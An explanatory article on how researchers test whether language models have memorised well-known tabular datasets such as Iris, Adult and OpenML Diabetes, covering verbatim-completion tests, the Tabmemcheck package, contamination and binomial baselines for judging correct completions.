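# Testing whether a language model has memorised a tabular dataset

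## What does it mean for a language model to have memorised a table?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting a neural network until it predicts well what comes next in a very large body of writing, much of it copied from the public web. That writing includes data files, some of which hold tables that researchers have used for decades to compare prediction methods, such as the measurements of 150 iris flowers, the passenger list of the Titanic, and an extract from the 1994 US census. A model has memorised such a table verbatim when it can output the rows character for character.

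Whether a model has memorised a table matters mainly for evaluation. Researchers now write rows of these same tables as text and ask a language model to predict a missing column. If the model can recite the table, a high score may reflect recall and tell us little about how it would handle new data. In *Elephants Never Forget*, the main study of the problem, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) say that without careful controls they might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4 frequently beats traditional statistical algorithms after seeing a few example rows. Memorisation is also a privacy risk, because a model could expose rows about patients or survey respondents that nobody meant to publish.

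### What the model does and what a tester sees

The long first phase of training, on general text, goes by the name of pre-training. The text enters the network as tokens, short strings that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. For every position the network computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. With a score z_i for token i, the probability is

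p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the user can often choose. A high temperature spreads the probability over many tokens and makes the output varied. As T approaches 0 all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token, so "temperature 0" means that the program always takes that one. Bordt and colleagues run all their memorisation tests this way, which keeps random draws out of the answers.

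A network fresh from pre-training is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so a tester who gives it half a data file can expect it to try the other half. Most commercial products are chat models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. This further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal even when it includes no tables. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, trained the base model Llama-3-8B on about 50,000 general instructions that contained no tabular data, and its mean accuracy on 119 table-classification tasks rose from 47.7% to 58.6%. A chat model's responses to a tester therefore depend on its later training as well as its pre-training.

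Outsiders usually reach the strongest models through an API (application programming interface), sending text and receiving text back. Some APIs also return log probabilities for a few candidate tokens, but many return none. In an earlier, shorter paper that shares the title *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) assume that a tester can query a model like GPT-4 or Claude 2 but can't see its training data, architecture or token probabilities.

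### The table as a text file

Mathematically, the rows and columns of a table have no order. Rearranging them leaves the information the same, which Gorla and Puduppully count among the properties that set tables apart from text and images. But most well-known tables circulate as one particular CSV ("comma-separated values") file, in which each row is a line and commas separate the cells. That file fixes the order of the rows, the names of the columns and the number of decimals. Bordt and colleagues call it the table's canonical representation and point out that it is just a text document, which may end up in pre-training data like any other.

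A canonical file can contain its own mistakes. The statistician Ronald Fisher published the Iris measurements in 1936, but most people download the version on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* page. According to that page, the file differs from Fisher's article in the fourth value for the 35th flower and the second and third values for the 38th. A model that reproduced those errors would be reproducing the file or a copy of it, not Fisher's printed table.

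Copies and fragments of the Titanic training file are common. The documentation for *titanic*, an R package on CRAN, shows the file's first rows. So does *Working with Pandas*, a teaching notebook from FHV, an Austrian university, but its text differs from the CSV text, with spaces instead of commas, an extra row number on each line, and the name of Mrs Cumings cut off in the middle. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts another copy, in which passengers 101 to 105 are visible.

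The first rows of a table probably circulate much more widely than the rest. Data scientists who load a table tend to call head(), which prints the first few rows, and then publish the notebook with that output included. Bordt and colleagues noticed that a web search for a table's first rows often gives results, while a search for random rows does not. They infer that the first rows appear more often in training data. If this plausible hypothesis is right, a model trained on "the table" may have been trained on only ten of its thousands of rows.

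### Four things to keep apart

Take one line from a table that the data-sharing site OpenML distributes under the name "diabetes":

`6,148,72,35,0,33.6,0.627,50,1`

It describes a woman of 50 who had been pregnant six times. Her plasma glucose was 148, her diastolic blood pressure was 72, and the skin fold on her upper arm was 35 millimetres thick. The 0 is in the place of her insulin level and is almost certainly a missing value. Her body mass index was 33.6. The 0.627 is her "diabetes pedigree function", a score for family history of diabetes, and the final 1 means she tested positive.

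Exposure means that this line was in the training data. It need not leave any visible trace in what the model writes. The same row can be set out as text in different ways, called serialisations. OpenML's file ends the row with "tested_positive" where other copies have a 1, and it shortens the column names to "preg", "plas" and so on. When Bordt and colleagues ask a model for a prediction, they write the row as "Pregnancies = 6.0, Glucose = 148.0" and so on. A model may have been trained on the values in one serialisation but not in another.

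Dataset knowledge is knowledge about the table, which a model can have without having been trained on any of its rows. For example, a model could learn from Sigillito's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the description that accompanies the file, that the table has 768 rows and eight measurements, and that all the patients were women of Pima heritage, at least 21 years old, living near Phoenix, Arizona. Similarly, Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could correctly list the values allowed in the occupation column of the census table Adult, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page lists all fourteen, from "Tech-support" to "Armed-Forces". A correct list therefore shows that the model's training data included a description of the table, but not that it included the rows.

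A model may also know the table's distribution, meaning which values are common and how they go together. In the diabetes table, the mean glucose reading is about 121 with a standard deviation of 32, and 268 of the 768 women tested positive. Someone who knew such patterns could invent the row `5,151,70,31,0,34.2,0.581,46,1`, which looks real but describes no actual person. Language models can do this quite well. Bordt and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, generate 1,000 rows of a table of Californian house prices at temperature 0.7. The correlations between columns were very close to those in the real data, yet only 0.1% of the generated rows were copies of real ones.

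Verbatim memorisation is the ability to output the actual line. Given the rows before it, the model writes this exact row, or given the row's other values, it fills in 0.627. The two papers by Bordt and his co-authors define the term a little differently. In the earlier one, memorisation means that the model contains more information about the rows than anyone could learn by sampling from the true distribution. This definition separates verbatim memorisation from the previous ability and covers even a single cell. In the later one, a table counts as memorised if the model can consistently generate it. The second definition is easier to turn into a test, but it depends heavily on what counts as "consistently".

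### Contamination

Contamination is a fault in an evaluation that occurs when the test data were also in the model's training data. Memorisation is an ability of the model, and a model that can recite all of Iris causes no contamination unless someone tests it on Iris. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) stress in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* that contamination can also spoil a result without any verbatim recall, because earlier exposure need only give the model some usable knowledge of the test data.

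If a model's training data are public, testers can establish contamination by searching them. Gorla and Puduppully did this for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama-3-8B that its developers had trained further on about 4 million tables, since released, from GitHub and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For one test table, on women's participation in the US labour force, they found all 753 rows in the training data with the correct answers attached. Tabula-8B had scored 99.6% on that table. Some column names differed slightly between the two copies ("kids618" in one, "k618" in the other), so a search for exact matches of whole lines could have missed the overlap. Testers can't search the training data of an API-only model, so they prompt the model to continue the file instead.

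How far contamination leads to memorisation depends a good deal on repetition. Bordt and colleagues treat memorisation as the extreme case of contamination, in which a table recurs in the training data so often that the model can generate it. *FlexTab* (2026), which presents a comparatively small model built for tables, describes a case near the other end. It reports considerable overlap between the model's training tables and the tables used to test it, but gives reasons to expect no meaningful memorisation. The model saw each table only a few times in training, and each time in an altered and partial form, with a randomly chosen column to predict. This argument rests on the training procedure, and the paper calls the effect of contamination hard to estimate.

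### Why an exact row is evidence

The tests rest on an argument from Bordt and colleagues. The cells of a table like the diabetes one are realisations of random variables, meaning that they are partly due to chance. You can't work out from general medical knowledge whether the woman in the example has a pedigree score of 0.627 or 0.631. A predictor that has never seen the table can at best give the most probable value each time, and it will be right only as often as that value occurs. If a model nonetheless gives the recorded values again and again, and the tester did not put them in the prompt, it must have got them from the data during training.

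The words "again and again" matter because many lucky guesses in a row are much less likely than one. Suppose the best possible guesser gets a certain column right with probability q, independently for each row. It then gets all of n rows right with probability qⁿ. If q = 0.05, one guess in twenty succeeds, so a single hit is unremarkable, but ten hits out of ten would happen about once in ten trillion attempts.

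The argument works well for the pedigree column, which has 517 different values in 768 rows. It does not work for columns whose values follow a fixed pattern. Adult records each person's education in words and again as a number, so "Bachelors" always comes with 13. The Titanic file numbers its passengers from 1 to 891. Correct answers in such columns are not evidence that a model has memorised the table, because it could have worked them out from the pattern.

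Researchers studied memorisation in language models before they applied the idea to tables. In papers from 2019 and 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described "canaries", random strings that a researcher can plant in training data and later try to extract from the model. The measurements in a table can serve the same purpose, although nobody planted them deliberately and there is no record of which models were trained on them.

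### The tables

The same six public tables appear in nearly all of this research. Iris, Wine and Adult are in the UCI archive, whose *Wine* page (1991) and *Adult* page give the figures below. The Titanic figures come from a profile of the file by YData, which makes data-analysis software. The Diabetes figures come from Sigillito, and the California Housing figures from Bordt and colleagues.

| Table | Rows | Columns | What a row describes | Origin |
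|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 5 | A flower: four measurements and its species | Fisher's article of 1936 |
| Wine | 178 | 14 | A wine: 13 chemical measurements and its grape variety | One region of Italy; in the archive since 1991 |
| Titanic | 891 | 12 | A passenger: name, age, fare, survival and so on | A beginners' competition on the data-science site Kaggle |
| OpenML Diabetes | 768 | 9 | A patient: eight measurements and a diagnosis | A US national health institute; donated in 1990 |
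| Adult | 48,842 | 15 | A person: 14 attributes and whether income exceeds $50,000 | 1994 US census data |
| California Housing | 20,640 | 10 | A district: location, housing, income, median house value | An article by Pace and Barry, 1997 |

Adult is especially convenient for testing. It has 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows, and Bordt and colleagues note that their order is known to be random, so one row doesn't help predict the next. It also has a column called "fnlwgt" whose values are almost unique. These are survey weights, which the Census Bureau adjusts to match independent estimates of the US population, according to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset* page. The weights have little to do with a person's other attributes, so they are very hard to guess.

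For comparison, Bordt and colleagues needed tables that could not have been in the models' training data, or were at least unlikely to be. Spaceship Titanic, which Kaggle released in 2022, is a synthetic table about a fictional accident in space, with 8,693 training rows. They built two more tables, ACS Income and ACS Travel, from the 2022 American Community Survey, using a method that other researchers had published in 2021. ACS Income is designed to resemble Adult. They also made a small table, ICU, with ten characteristics for each of 102 patients, where the task is to predict whether a patient is in intensive or intermediate care. The ICU file was new, but the hospital data behind it had been in a public Harvard archive since 2018.

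The fifth comparison table, FICO, holds 23 facts about each applicant's credit history. It is older, but people can download it only after signing a data usage agreement. Researchers who signed have written about it publicly, which may be how the column names became public. In a conversation with Bordt and colleagues, GPT-4 generated a reply denying knowledge of the names, but then listed them under a different prompt.

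Whether a table is new to a model depends on when the model's training data ends. The first versions of GPT-4 had training data up to 2021, so it didn't include tables published in 2022 or later. A later version, with data up to December 2023, could give the column names and typical values of Spaceship Titanic, although Bordt and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the rows. By the end of 2026, that table will have been on the web for four years, so anyone testing a current model needs newer tables for comparison.

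## How do the verbatim-completion tests work?

In a verbatim-completion test, the tester gives a model part of a data file, asks for a missing part, and compares the answer with the file character by character. Researchers developed the procedure for ordinary text some years before anyone applied it to tables.

### Where the method came from

The method goes back to two papers by Carlini's group, published at conferences in 2019 and 2021, each a year after its preprint. The first uses canaries, which are sentences planted in the training data, while the second extracts text that was already there. For their first experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to about 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network to predict the text one character at a time. When they gave the network the sentence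 up to "078-" and repeatedly took the most likely next character, it produced the rest of the number. The network had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to store all the news articles, yet it had memorised a random number that occurred in them once.

GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on ordinary web pages, was a harder target. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had it generate a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI that over 600 of them were exact copies of training data. They also proposed calling a string s extractable from a model if some prompt c makes s the model's most likely continuation. They note that this definition includes trivial cases, because the prompt could be "Repeat the following sentence" followed by s.

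*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives a stricter definition, on which the tests for tables are directly modelled. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, prompted with the k tokens that come just before s in the training data, produces s by greedy decoding (temperature 0). For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Researchers call the prompt the prefix and s the suffix. According to *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), this is still a common way to measure memorisation.

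In a CSV file, any row can serve as the suffix, with the rows above it as the prefix. The definition of memorisation assumes that the researcher knows the training data. Someone who can only query the model through an API, and does not know what it was trained on, can instead take a public file that may have been in the training data and treat a successful continuation as evidence that it was.

Kıcıman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a table of paired variables that researchers use to test whether a method can tell cause from effect. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), they gave each model the first columns of a row, including its ID and the variable names, and asked for the remaining columns. GPT-3.5 completed 58% of the cells and 19% of the rows correctly, and GPT-4 completed 61% and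 25%. The figures for whole rows are better evidence of memorisation, because in most tables some cells are easy to guess.

Another forerunner, *Speak, Memory* (2023), tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on passages from novels. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained exactly one name, which the researchers removed and asked the model to supply. General knowledge of English helps little with this task because the passage contains no other names. The researchers chose it partly because OpenAI's API did not give word probabilities at the time, so they needed a test that used only the model's text output.

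Bordt and colleagues presented four tests for tables at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. They say that two of the tests closely follow Carlini's work and a third resembles the test on novels. Their longer 2024 paper uses the same tests on a somewhat different set of tables and adds five open models.

### The prompt

A base model will continue the file, but a chat model might instead describe the table or reply that it can't access files. To prevent this, Bordt and colleagues first tell the model that it is an "autocomplete bot for tabular datasets", then give it worked examples of the task, known as few-shot examples.

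A chat API gives the model a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's, and the tester can write both kinds. In each example, the user message contains the start of a file and the assistant message contains the true continuation. The final user message contains rows from the table under test. The model then writes the next assistant message, and after several examples in which the assistant only continued a file, it will usually do the same.

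For the header test, the examples come from other tables. For example, the printed prompt for Adult first shows the beginnings of Iris and California Housing with their continuations. This shows the model the form of the answer without revealing anything about Adult. Bordt and colleagues call this "zero-knowledge prompting". They take the examples from Iris, Adult, Titanic, Wine and California Housing, and when they test one of these five, they replace it with OpenML Diabetes.

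In the printed prompts for the other tests, the examples come from the table under test. This helps the model more, because it can see which values are typical and guess accordingly. It still can't work out a random value in the missing row unless that row appears elsewhere in the prompt. In a table as small as Iris, a few blocks of rows make up a good part of the file, so a tester should check for such overlaps.

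The examples may also affect recall. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* observes that most earlier research gave the model only a prefix. The paper compares the probability of the same suffix with and without other text around the prefix, to see whether added context makes the model more or less likely to reproduce memorised text. A few-shot prompt always adds such context, so a model that fails with one set of examples may still succeed with another.

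All four tests use greedy decoding.

### The header test

The tester shows the model the top of the file, including the column names, and stops partway through a row. Bordt and colleagues do this four times for each table, cutting at a random position in rows 2, 4, 6 and 8. The printed prompt for Adult ends at "Handlers-cleane", so the model has to finish the word "cleaners", complete the row and continue with the rows below.

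A model passes the test if the best of its four answers completes at least the next row exactly. This rule is lenient, but a stricter one would have changed little, because for every table the models completed either many rows or none.

Bordt and his co-authors wrote the Python package Tabmemcheck to run the tests. The Python Package Index (PyPI) page for an early version, titled *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*, has an example with the Iris dataset and Llama-2-70b, a base model from Meta. The prompt contains the column names and the first four flowers, and ends partway through the fifth flower's row, after "5,3." The model correctly completed the row with "6,1.4,0.2,Iris-setosa" and then gave the next nine flowers without a mistake.

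A pass shows that the model has memorised the first rows of the file. People print these rows in notebooks more often than any others, so a pass is no evidence that the model has memorised the rest. The test works with any kind of column, but it needs a canonical file. If a tester has sorted the rows or exported them from a database, the first rows may be ones that nobody has published in that order. The first rows must also be hard to predict, because a model could easily continue a table that starts with consecutive dates and a column of zeros without ever having seen it.

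### The row completion test

Here the tester picks a random place in the file, shows the model a block of consecutive rows, and asks for the next row. The blocks in the printed Titanic prompt are 15 rows long. One runs from passenger 613 to 627, and the model has to supply passenger 628. For most of the larger tables, Bordt and colleagues repeated this for 250 rows. They tested 136 rows on Iris and 164 on Wine, which is every row with at least 15 lines above it, counting the header line.

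The prompt includes many rows because some memorisation becomes visible only with a long enough prefix, as *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* found. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that a longer piece of the original text can raise the probability of the correct continuation. It adds that this should help only if the model has memorised the text.

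The score is the number of rows that the model gives exactly. To show how far off the other answers are, the package uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. A change can be an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of string a and the first j characters of string b, then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and

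d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the i-th character of a equals the j-th character of b, and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the next row in the file describes the diabetes patient from the previous section, `6,148,72,35,0,33.6,0.627,50,1`. If the model gives exactly this line, no changes are needed, so the distance is 0 and the row counts as correct. If it instead gives the plausible but invented row `5,151,70,31,0,34.2,0.581,46,1`, we only need to count the substitutions in each cell, because both lines have 29 characters with the commas in the same places.

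| | Pregnancies | Glucose | Blood pressure | Skin fold | Insulin | BMI | Pedigree | Age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 6 | 148 | 72 | 35 | 0 | 33.6 | 0.627 | 50 | 1 |
| Answer | 5 | 151 | 70 | 31 | 0 | 34.2 | 0.581 | 46 | 1 |
| Changes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Insertions and deletions can't reduce the number of edits here, so the distance is 12 and the row counts as wrong. They matter when the model leaves a character out. If it writes 3.6 instead of 33.6 and gets everything else right, the distance is 1, whereas a position-by-position comparison would mark nearly everything after the gap as an error.

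The Levenshtein distance measures how similarly two values are spelled, not how close they are as numbers. Writing 0.628 for 0.627 is one change, and so is writing 9.627. A model that gives an Iris row as `4.9,3.0,1.4,0.2` when the tester's file has `4.9,3,1.4,0.2` is two characters off and fails, even though every measurement is right. It therefore helps to read the wrong answers as well as count them.

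The workshop paper by Bordt and colleagues also describes a way to use partly correct answers when a file's rows are in random order. The tester measures how similar each answer is to the true next row and to a row picked at random from the table. If the model has no memory of the file, the two similarities should be about equal on average. If the answers are closer to the true next rows, a t-test (a standard test for a difference between averages) can show whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. This would not work in a sorted file, because neighbouring rows resemble each other anyway.

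Success at many random places in the file shows that the model has memorised the body as well as the top. The test can be run on any file with a canonical order, but the result means little if the rows are easy to predict or often repeat. The package prints the share of duplicate rows as a warning. For FICO the share is 5.61%, and one row that a model "recalled" was made up of missing-value codes and occurs many times in the table.

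### The feature completion test

In this test, the tester takes a random row, removes the value in one column, and gives the model all the others. The column should have unique or nearly unique values, such as names or measurements with many decimals. Only an exact match counts. For the Adult dataset, the missing value is the survey weight, "fnlwgt". The printed prompt has five complete examples from other rows, followed by details of a 28-year-old federal employee, such as education, occupation and working hours. The model has to fill in the six-digit weight.

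This is the table version of the missing-name test in *Speak, Memory*. Unlike the header and row completion tests, it leaves the rows above out of the prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the tester's copy of the file has the same row order as the copy in the training data. The prompt also writes each value as "Age = 28" instead of using the CSV format, so a model that passes can connect the values of a row even when they are set out differently from the file.

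A pass shows that the model has memorised individual values from rows throughout the table. It doesn't show that the model could recite those rows in full, since the tester has supplied the rest of each row. If the tester doesn't choose a column, the package picks one and reports what percentage of its values are unique. The figure is 66.48% for the weights in Adult, about the same as for the pedigree score in OpenML Diabetes.

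Some tables have no suitable column. The measurements in Iris all have one decimal place and often repeat, so Bordt and colleagues did not run the test on that dataset. For ACS Income and ACS Travel they used a person's occupation, which is a weak choice because many people share an occupation and education is a good predictor of it. A model can therefore be expected to get a few of 25 answers right by guessing.

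### The first token test

This test uses the same prompts as row completion, but the tester looks only at the first token of the answer, usually the first digit or two of the next row. In the Adult dataset, this is the beginning of a person's age.

Scoring only the first token makes the test more sensitive to partial memory than scoring the whole row. A model that gets each cell right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would complete a row of 15 cells only 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% of the time, but would get the first cell right 90% of the time. But a first token is also easy to guess, so a single correct answer is very weak evidence of memorisation, and the tester has to compare the success rate over many rows with a baseline.

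If the rows are in random order, earlier rows don't help predict the next one, so the baseline is the success rate of always giving the most common first token. Bordt and colleagues report a baseline of 26% on Adult, so a model that had never seen the table would get at most about 65 of 250 answers right on average. GPT-4 got 68, which is not evidence of memorisation. If the order may not be random, they also train two conventional predictors, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, to predict the first token from the rows before it. The baseline is then the success rate of the best of the three methods.

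The baseline depends on what counts as the first token. In an example on PyPI, GPT-3.5 gets 37 out of 100 first tokens right on Adult, while always guessing the most common token gets 50 right. The gap between this 50% baseline and the paper's 26% is too large to be due to chance, so the two runs probably cut the token at different points. A model's score should only be compared with a baseline from the same run.

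A tester who doesn't know how the rows were ordered can use the package's row independence test, which predicts a column's values from the rows above. If the predictions are clearly better than always guessing the column's mean, the rows are not independent. Failing to find such a pattern doesn't prove that the rows are independent.

The first token test has to be left out most often. Titanic rows begin with the passenger number, so a model can get every first token right by counting. Wine rows begin with the grape variety, and the file lists one variety after another. California Housing rows begin with the longitude, and neighbouring rows are usually neighbouring districts. The baseline for both Wine and California Housing is 95%, which leaves almost no room for a model to do better. The setup for all eleven tables in the longer paper was as follows.

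| Table | Rows requested in the row completion test | Column removed in the feature completion test | Baseline in the first token test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 136 | None suitable | 50% |
| Wine | 164 | Malic acid | 95%, test not run |
| Titanic | 250 | Name | Test not run |
| OpenML Diabetes | 250 | Pedigree score | 25% |
| Adult | 250 | Survey weight | 26% |
| California Housing | 250 | Median income | 95%, test not run |
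| FICO | 250 | Months since oldest account opened | 47% |
| Spaceship Titanic | 250 | Name | Test not run |
| ICU | 25 | Glucose | Test not run |
| ACS Income | 25 | Occupation | Test not run |
| ACS Travel | 25 | Occupation | Test not run |

### Tests of dataset knowledge

Alongside the four completion tests, Bordt and colleagues use several tests of what a model knows about a table without reciting it.

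In the feature names test, the tester gives the model the table's name and the name of its first column, and asks for the other column names. The prompt again includes examples from other tables. The answers were easy to judge, because the models either listed the names exactly as they appear in the file or made up different ones.

In the feature values test, the tester asks the model to produce a typical row and checks by hand whether the values have the right form. In the Adult dataset, for example, a self-employed person should appear as "Self-emp-inc" or "Self-emp-not-inc", not as "self-employed".

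Two further tests use many such invented rows. One compares the most common value in each column with the most common value in the real table. The other draws rows at temperature 0.7 and computes the Pearson correlation for each pair of columns, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. If the correlations match those in the real table, even approximately, the model has learned how the columns relate. In the rows that a model invented for Titanic, the mean age was 28.8, compared with 30.3 in the file.

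The workshop paper also includes a conditional completion test, which gives the model the first few values of a row and has it continue from there. An answer counts as valid if some row in the table has that beginning and that next value. Bordt and colleagues compare the share of valid answers with the share obtained by drawing values at random from the column. On Adult, the models did at least as well as random draws in every column examined. They did significantly better in the column that gives education as a number, which is easy to infer from the column before it.

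Passing any of these tests is weaker evidence of exposure to the rows than verbatim recall is. Bordt and colleagues list four possible reasons for a valid completion: the model may have memorised the rows, learned the relations between the columns from them, learned similar relations from other tables, or be good at prediction in general. Only the first two require exposure to the table. A model can learn column names and permitted values from a description of the table alone. For the FICO dataset, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both list the column names, but the rows they generated did not reproduce the dataset's correlations.

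Bordt and colleagues nonetheless think a model is unlikely to complete every column of a table well without having seen the table, because most tables have some columns with peculiar distributions. That argument is reasonable for models from 2023, but it weakens as models get better at prediction. When a model recites a survey weight, the result remains as hard to explain without memorisation as before.

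### The tabmemcheck package

Tabmemcheck runs all of these tests except conditional completion, which its documentation doesn't list. The user supplies a CSV file and the name of a model, and can run the tests one by one or all together for a short report. Tabmemcheck can also print the full prompts and answers, which helps the user tell whether a model failed because it hasn't memorised the table or because it misunderstood the task. In a further test, the model must name the table from the first rows of its file.

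The package needs only the model's text output and, according to PyPI's page for version 0.1.0, does not use token probabilities. To connect a new model, the user writes a function that takes a prompt, a temperature and a maximum length and returns a string. The command-line tool in that version defaults to a temperature of 0 and a GPT-3.5 release from November 2023.

Version 0.1.6 adds functions that load well-known tables in altered forms to measure how much a model's predictions depend on recognising the data. *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Datasets*, a copy of the project's description on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, also links to an example with tables from MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of Kaggle competitions for testing AI agents. The newest model in this version's documentation is a GPT-4o release from August 2024, so the prompts predate the models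 that most people now want to test. The developers say on PyPI that their few-shot prompts work well for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and many other models, but not necessarily for all.

The developers say there is no general threshold for how many correct rows show that a model has memorised a table, because it depends on how much randomness the rows contain. Three correct rows out of 25 would be fairly strong evidence of memorisation for OpenML Diabetes, but could be luck for Iris.

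## When does a correct completion prove that the model saw the table?

A correct completion is evidence that a model saw a table only if a model that had not seen it would probably complete it incorrectly. To measure the strength of that evidence, a tester needs to know how often the best possible guesser would succeed and how far the model's score exceeds that rate.

### The chance of one lucky guess

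Suppose a prompt gives some information x and the model has to supply a missing value Y. A guesser who knows how such values behave in general, but has never seen the table, does best by naming the value that is most probable given x. The chance of success is then

q(x) = max_y P(Y = y | x),

and no other way of guessing does better. For the first token of a row in Adult, where the rows above are no help, q is 0.26.

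The probabilities here describe how such values arise in general, not how often they occur in the file. Probably only one woman in the diabetes table has had six pregnancies, a glucose reading of 148 and a body mass index of 33.6, so anyone with the file could look up her pedigree score and always be right. Someone without the file knows only that a wide range of scores is plausible for such a woman.

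Researchers usually measure how unpredictable a value is by its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ_y P(Y = y) log₂ P(Y = y),

which comes out in bits. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 1,000 equally likely values has about 10. In their workshop paper, Bordt and colleagues assume that a table has non-zero entropy, meaning that it doesn't just consist of copies of one row. That is a bare minimum, and a convincing test needs a good deal more.

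Entropy is also an average, so it can make a column look harder to guess than it is. If half the values in a 1,000-row column are 0 and the other half are all different, the entropy is about 5.5 bits, the same as for a choice among 45 equally likely values. A guesser would be right about 2% of the time with those 45 values, but would be right half the time in this column by always answering 0. Real tables have columns like this, for instance where 0 stands for a missing measurement. The share of the most likely value is therefore a better measure than entropy for judging false positives.

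A row is correct only if every cell is correct, so the chance of guessing a whole row is at most the chance of guessing its hardest cell. If the most common pedigree score belonged to 1% of patients, and the other columns did little to predict it, guessing would correctly complete at most about 1% of the Diabetes rows, however predictable the remaining cells were.

### From one guess to many

If each of n guesses succeeds independently with a probability of at most q, the chance of k or more successes is at most

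P(X ≥ k) = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^{n−j},

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. This is the binomial test, and a very small result means that luck is a poor explanation. When n is large, it is often easier to work out how many standard deviations the score lies above the expected number of successes:

z = (k − nq) / √(nq(1 − q)).

Applied to three correct rows out of 25, the binomial formula gives very different answers depending on how easy the rows are to guess.

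| Chance of guessing one row | Chance of at least 3 correct rows out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 46% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 2 in a million |

This is why the developers of Tabmemcheck, in the project description on PyPI, give no general threshold.

The formula overstates the evidence if the guesses are not independent. When a run of rows follows one pattern, a model that picks up the pattern scores many hits, but together these hits are little more evidence than a single one. The formula also overstates the evidence if a tester tries many tables, models and prompts and reports only the best result. Out of twenty tests at the usual 5% level, about one will give a false alarm by chance.

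Repeated attempts at the same row cause a similar problem. Suppose a tester samples m answers at a high temperature and counts the row as recalled if any of them is right. A guesser could name m different values, so the limit rises from q to as much as mq. With q = 0.1% and m = 100, the limit could reach 10%. At temperature 0 the model gives only one answer, so the limit stays at q.

### What the first token figures show

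Bordt and colleagues published baselines for only one of the four tests, the first token test, so a reader can do the whole calculation only for that test. They give counts for two models on four tables. The last two columns below come from applying the formula for z to those counts.

| Table | Baseline | Model | Correct | Expected at the baseline | Standard deviations above or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
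| Adult | 26% | GPT-3.5 | 59 of 250 | 65 | −0.9 |
| Adult | 26% | GPT-4 | 68 of 250 | 65 | +0.4 |
| OpenML Diabetes | 25% | GPT-3.5 | 42 of 250 | 62.5 | −3.0 |
| OpenML Diabetes | 25% | GPT-4 | 95 of 250 | 62.5 | +4.7 |
| Iris | 50% | GPT-3.5 | 88 of 136 | 68 | +3.4 |
| Iris | 50% | GPT-4 | 131 of 136 | 68 | +10.8 |
| FICO | 47% | GPT-3.5 | 119 of 250 | 117.5 | +0.2 |
| FICO | 47% | GPT-4 | 78 of 250 | 117.5 | −5.0 |

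GPT-4's score on Adult is no evidence of memorisation, because a guesser at the baseline rate would do at least as well more than a third of the time. On Diabetes, the same guesser would score 95 or more only about four times in a million. The baseline is an estimate, but a moderate error would not overturn this result. If the true baseline were 30%, the chance would still be only about 4 in 1,000. On Iris, even a guesser who was right 85% of the time would have an expected score 3.7 standard deviations below GPT-4's.

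If the rows are not in random order, the success rate of always giving the most common first token (the mode) may be far too low a baseline. In Wine, the most common of the three grape varieties makes up about 40% of the rows. But each variety forms a single block, so a program that copied the variety from the row above would be wrong only twice in the whole file. Compared with a 40% baseline, that program would appear to have memorised the table.

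This is why Bordt and colleagues use the best of the mode, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees as the baseline. The two trained predictors have an advantage over a language model that hasn't seen the table, because they learn from other parts of the same file. But such a model might still use a regularity that both predictors miss, so the workshop paper calls the comparison heuristic when the rows are not in random order.

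Some of the scores are far below the baseline. On FICO, GPT-4 got only 31% of the first tokens right, against a baseline of 47%. A model that doesn't remember a table won't necessarily guess as well as the baseline, so the test can miss real recall. The Diabetes figures suggest that it does. GPT-4 got 38% of the first tokens right on that dataset, where the baseline is 25%. If it recalled a share m of the first tokens and guessed the rest at the baseline rate, then 0.38 = m + 0.25(1 − m), which makes m about 17%. But GPT-4 reproduced 79 of 250 Diabetes rows (32%) in full in the row completion test, so it must have guessed much worse than the baseline when it didn't remember the first token.

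### Rows that are easier to guess than they look

Duplicate rows are the simplest reason a correct completion can mislead. In a printed example, GPT-4 completed only one of 25 FICO rows exactly, and it was the repeated row mentioned earlier, which consists of the code −9 over and over. If most of the duplicates in the file are this row, someone who always answered with it would get about one row in 25 right, as GPT-4 did.

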